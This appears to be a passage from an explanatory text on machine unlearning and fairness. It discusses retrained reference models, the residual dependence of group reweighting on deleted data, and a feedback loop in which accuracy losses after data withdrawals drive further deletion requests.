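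The formal definition of unlearning allows any training procedure, so the reference model can be fair. A company that uses the fairness penalty from the start can compare its unlearned model with one retrained in the same way, without a conflict between fairness and fidelity. The conflict arises when the original training ignored groups and the company wants to protect them only once deletions begin.

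Reweighting fits the definition less well because the weights depend on n_g, the group's original size, which counts the people who have asked to be forgotten. Strictly speaking, the reweighted model still depends on their data, although only through one number per group. A company could avoid this by fixing each group's share in advance, for example from population statistics. Both remedies also require the company to know each person's group, which raises the annotation problems described earlier.

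When members of a group withdraw their data and this makes the model less accurate for the group, the loss falls on members who stayed and on new users, who had no say in the withdrawals. Oesterling and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which worse accuracy leads more members to request deletion, lowering accuracy further. Their experiments don't test whether people would react this way.
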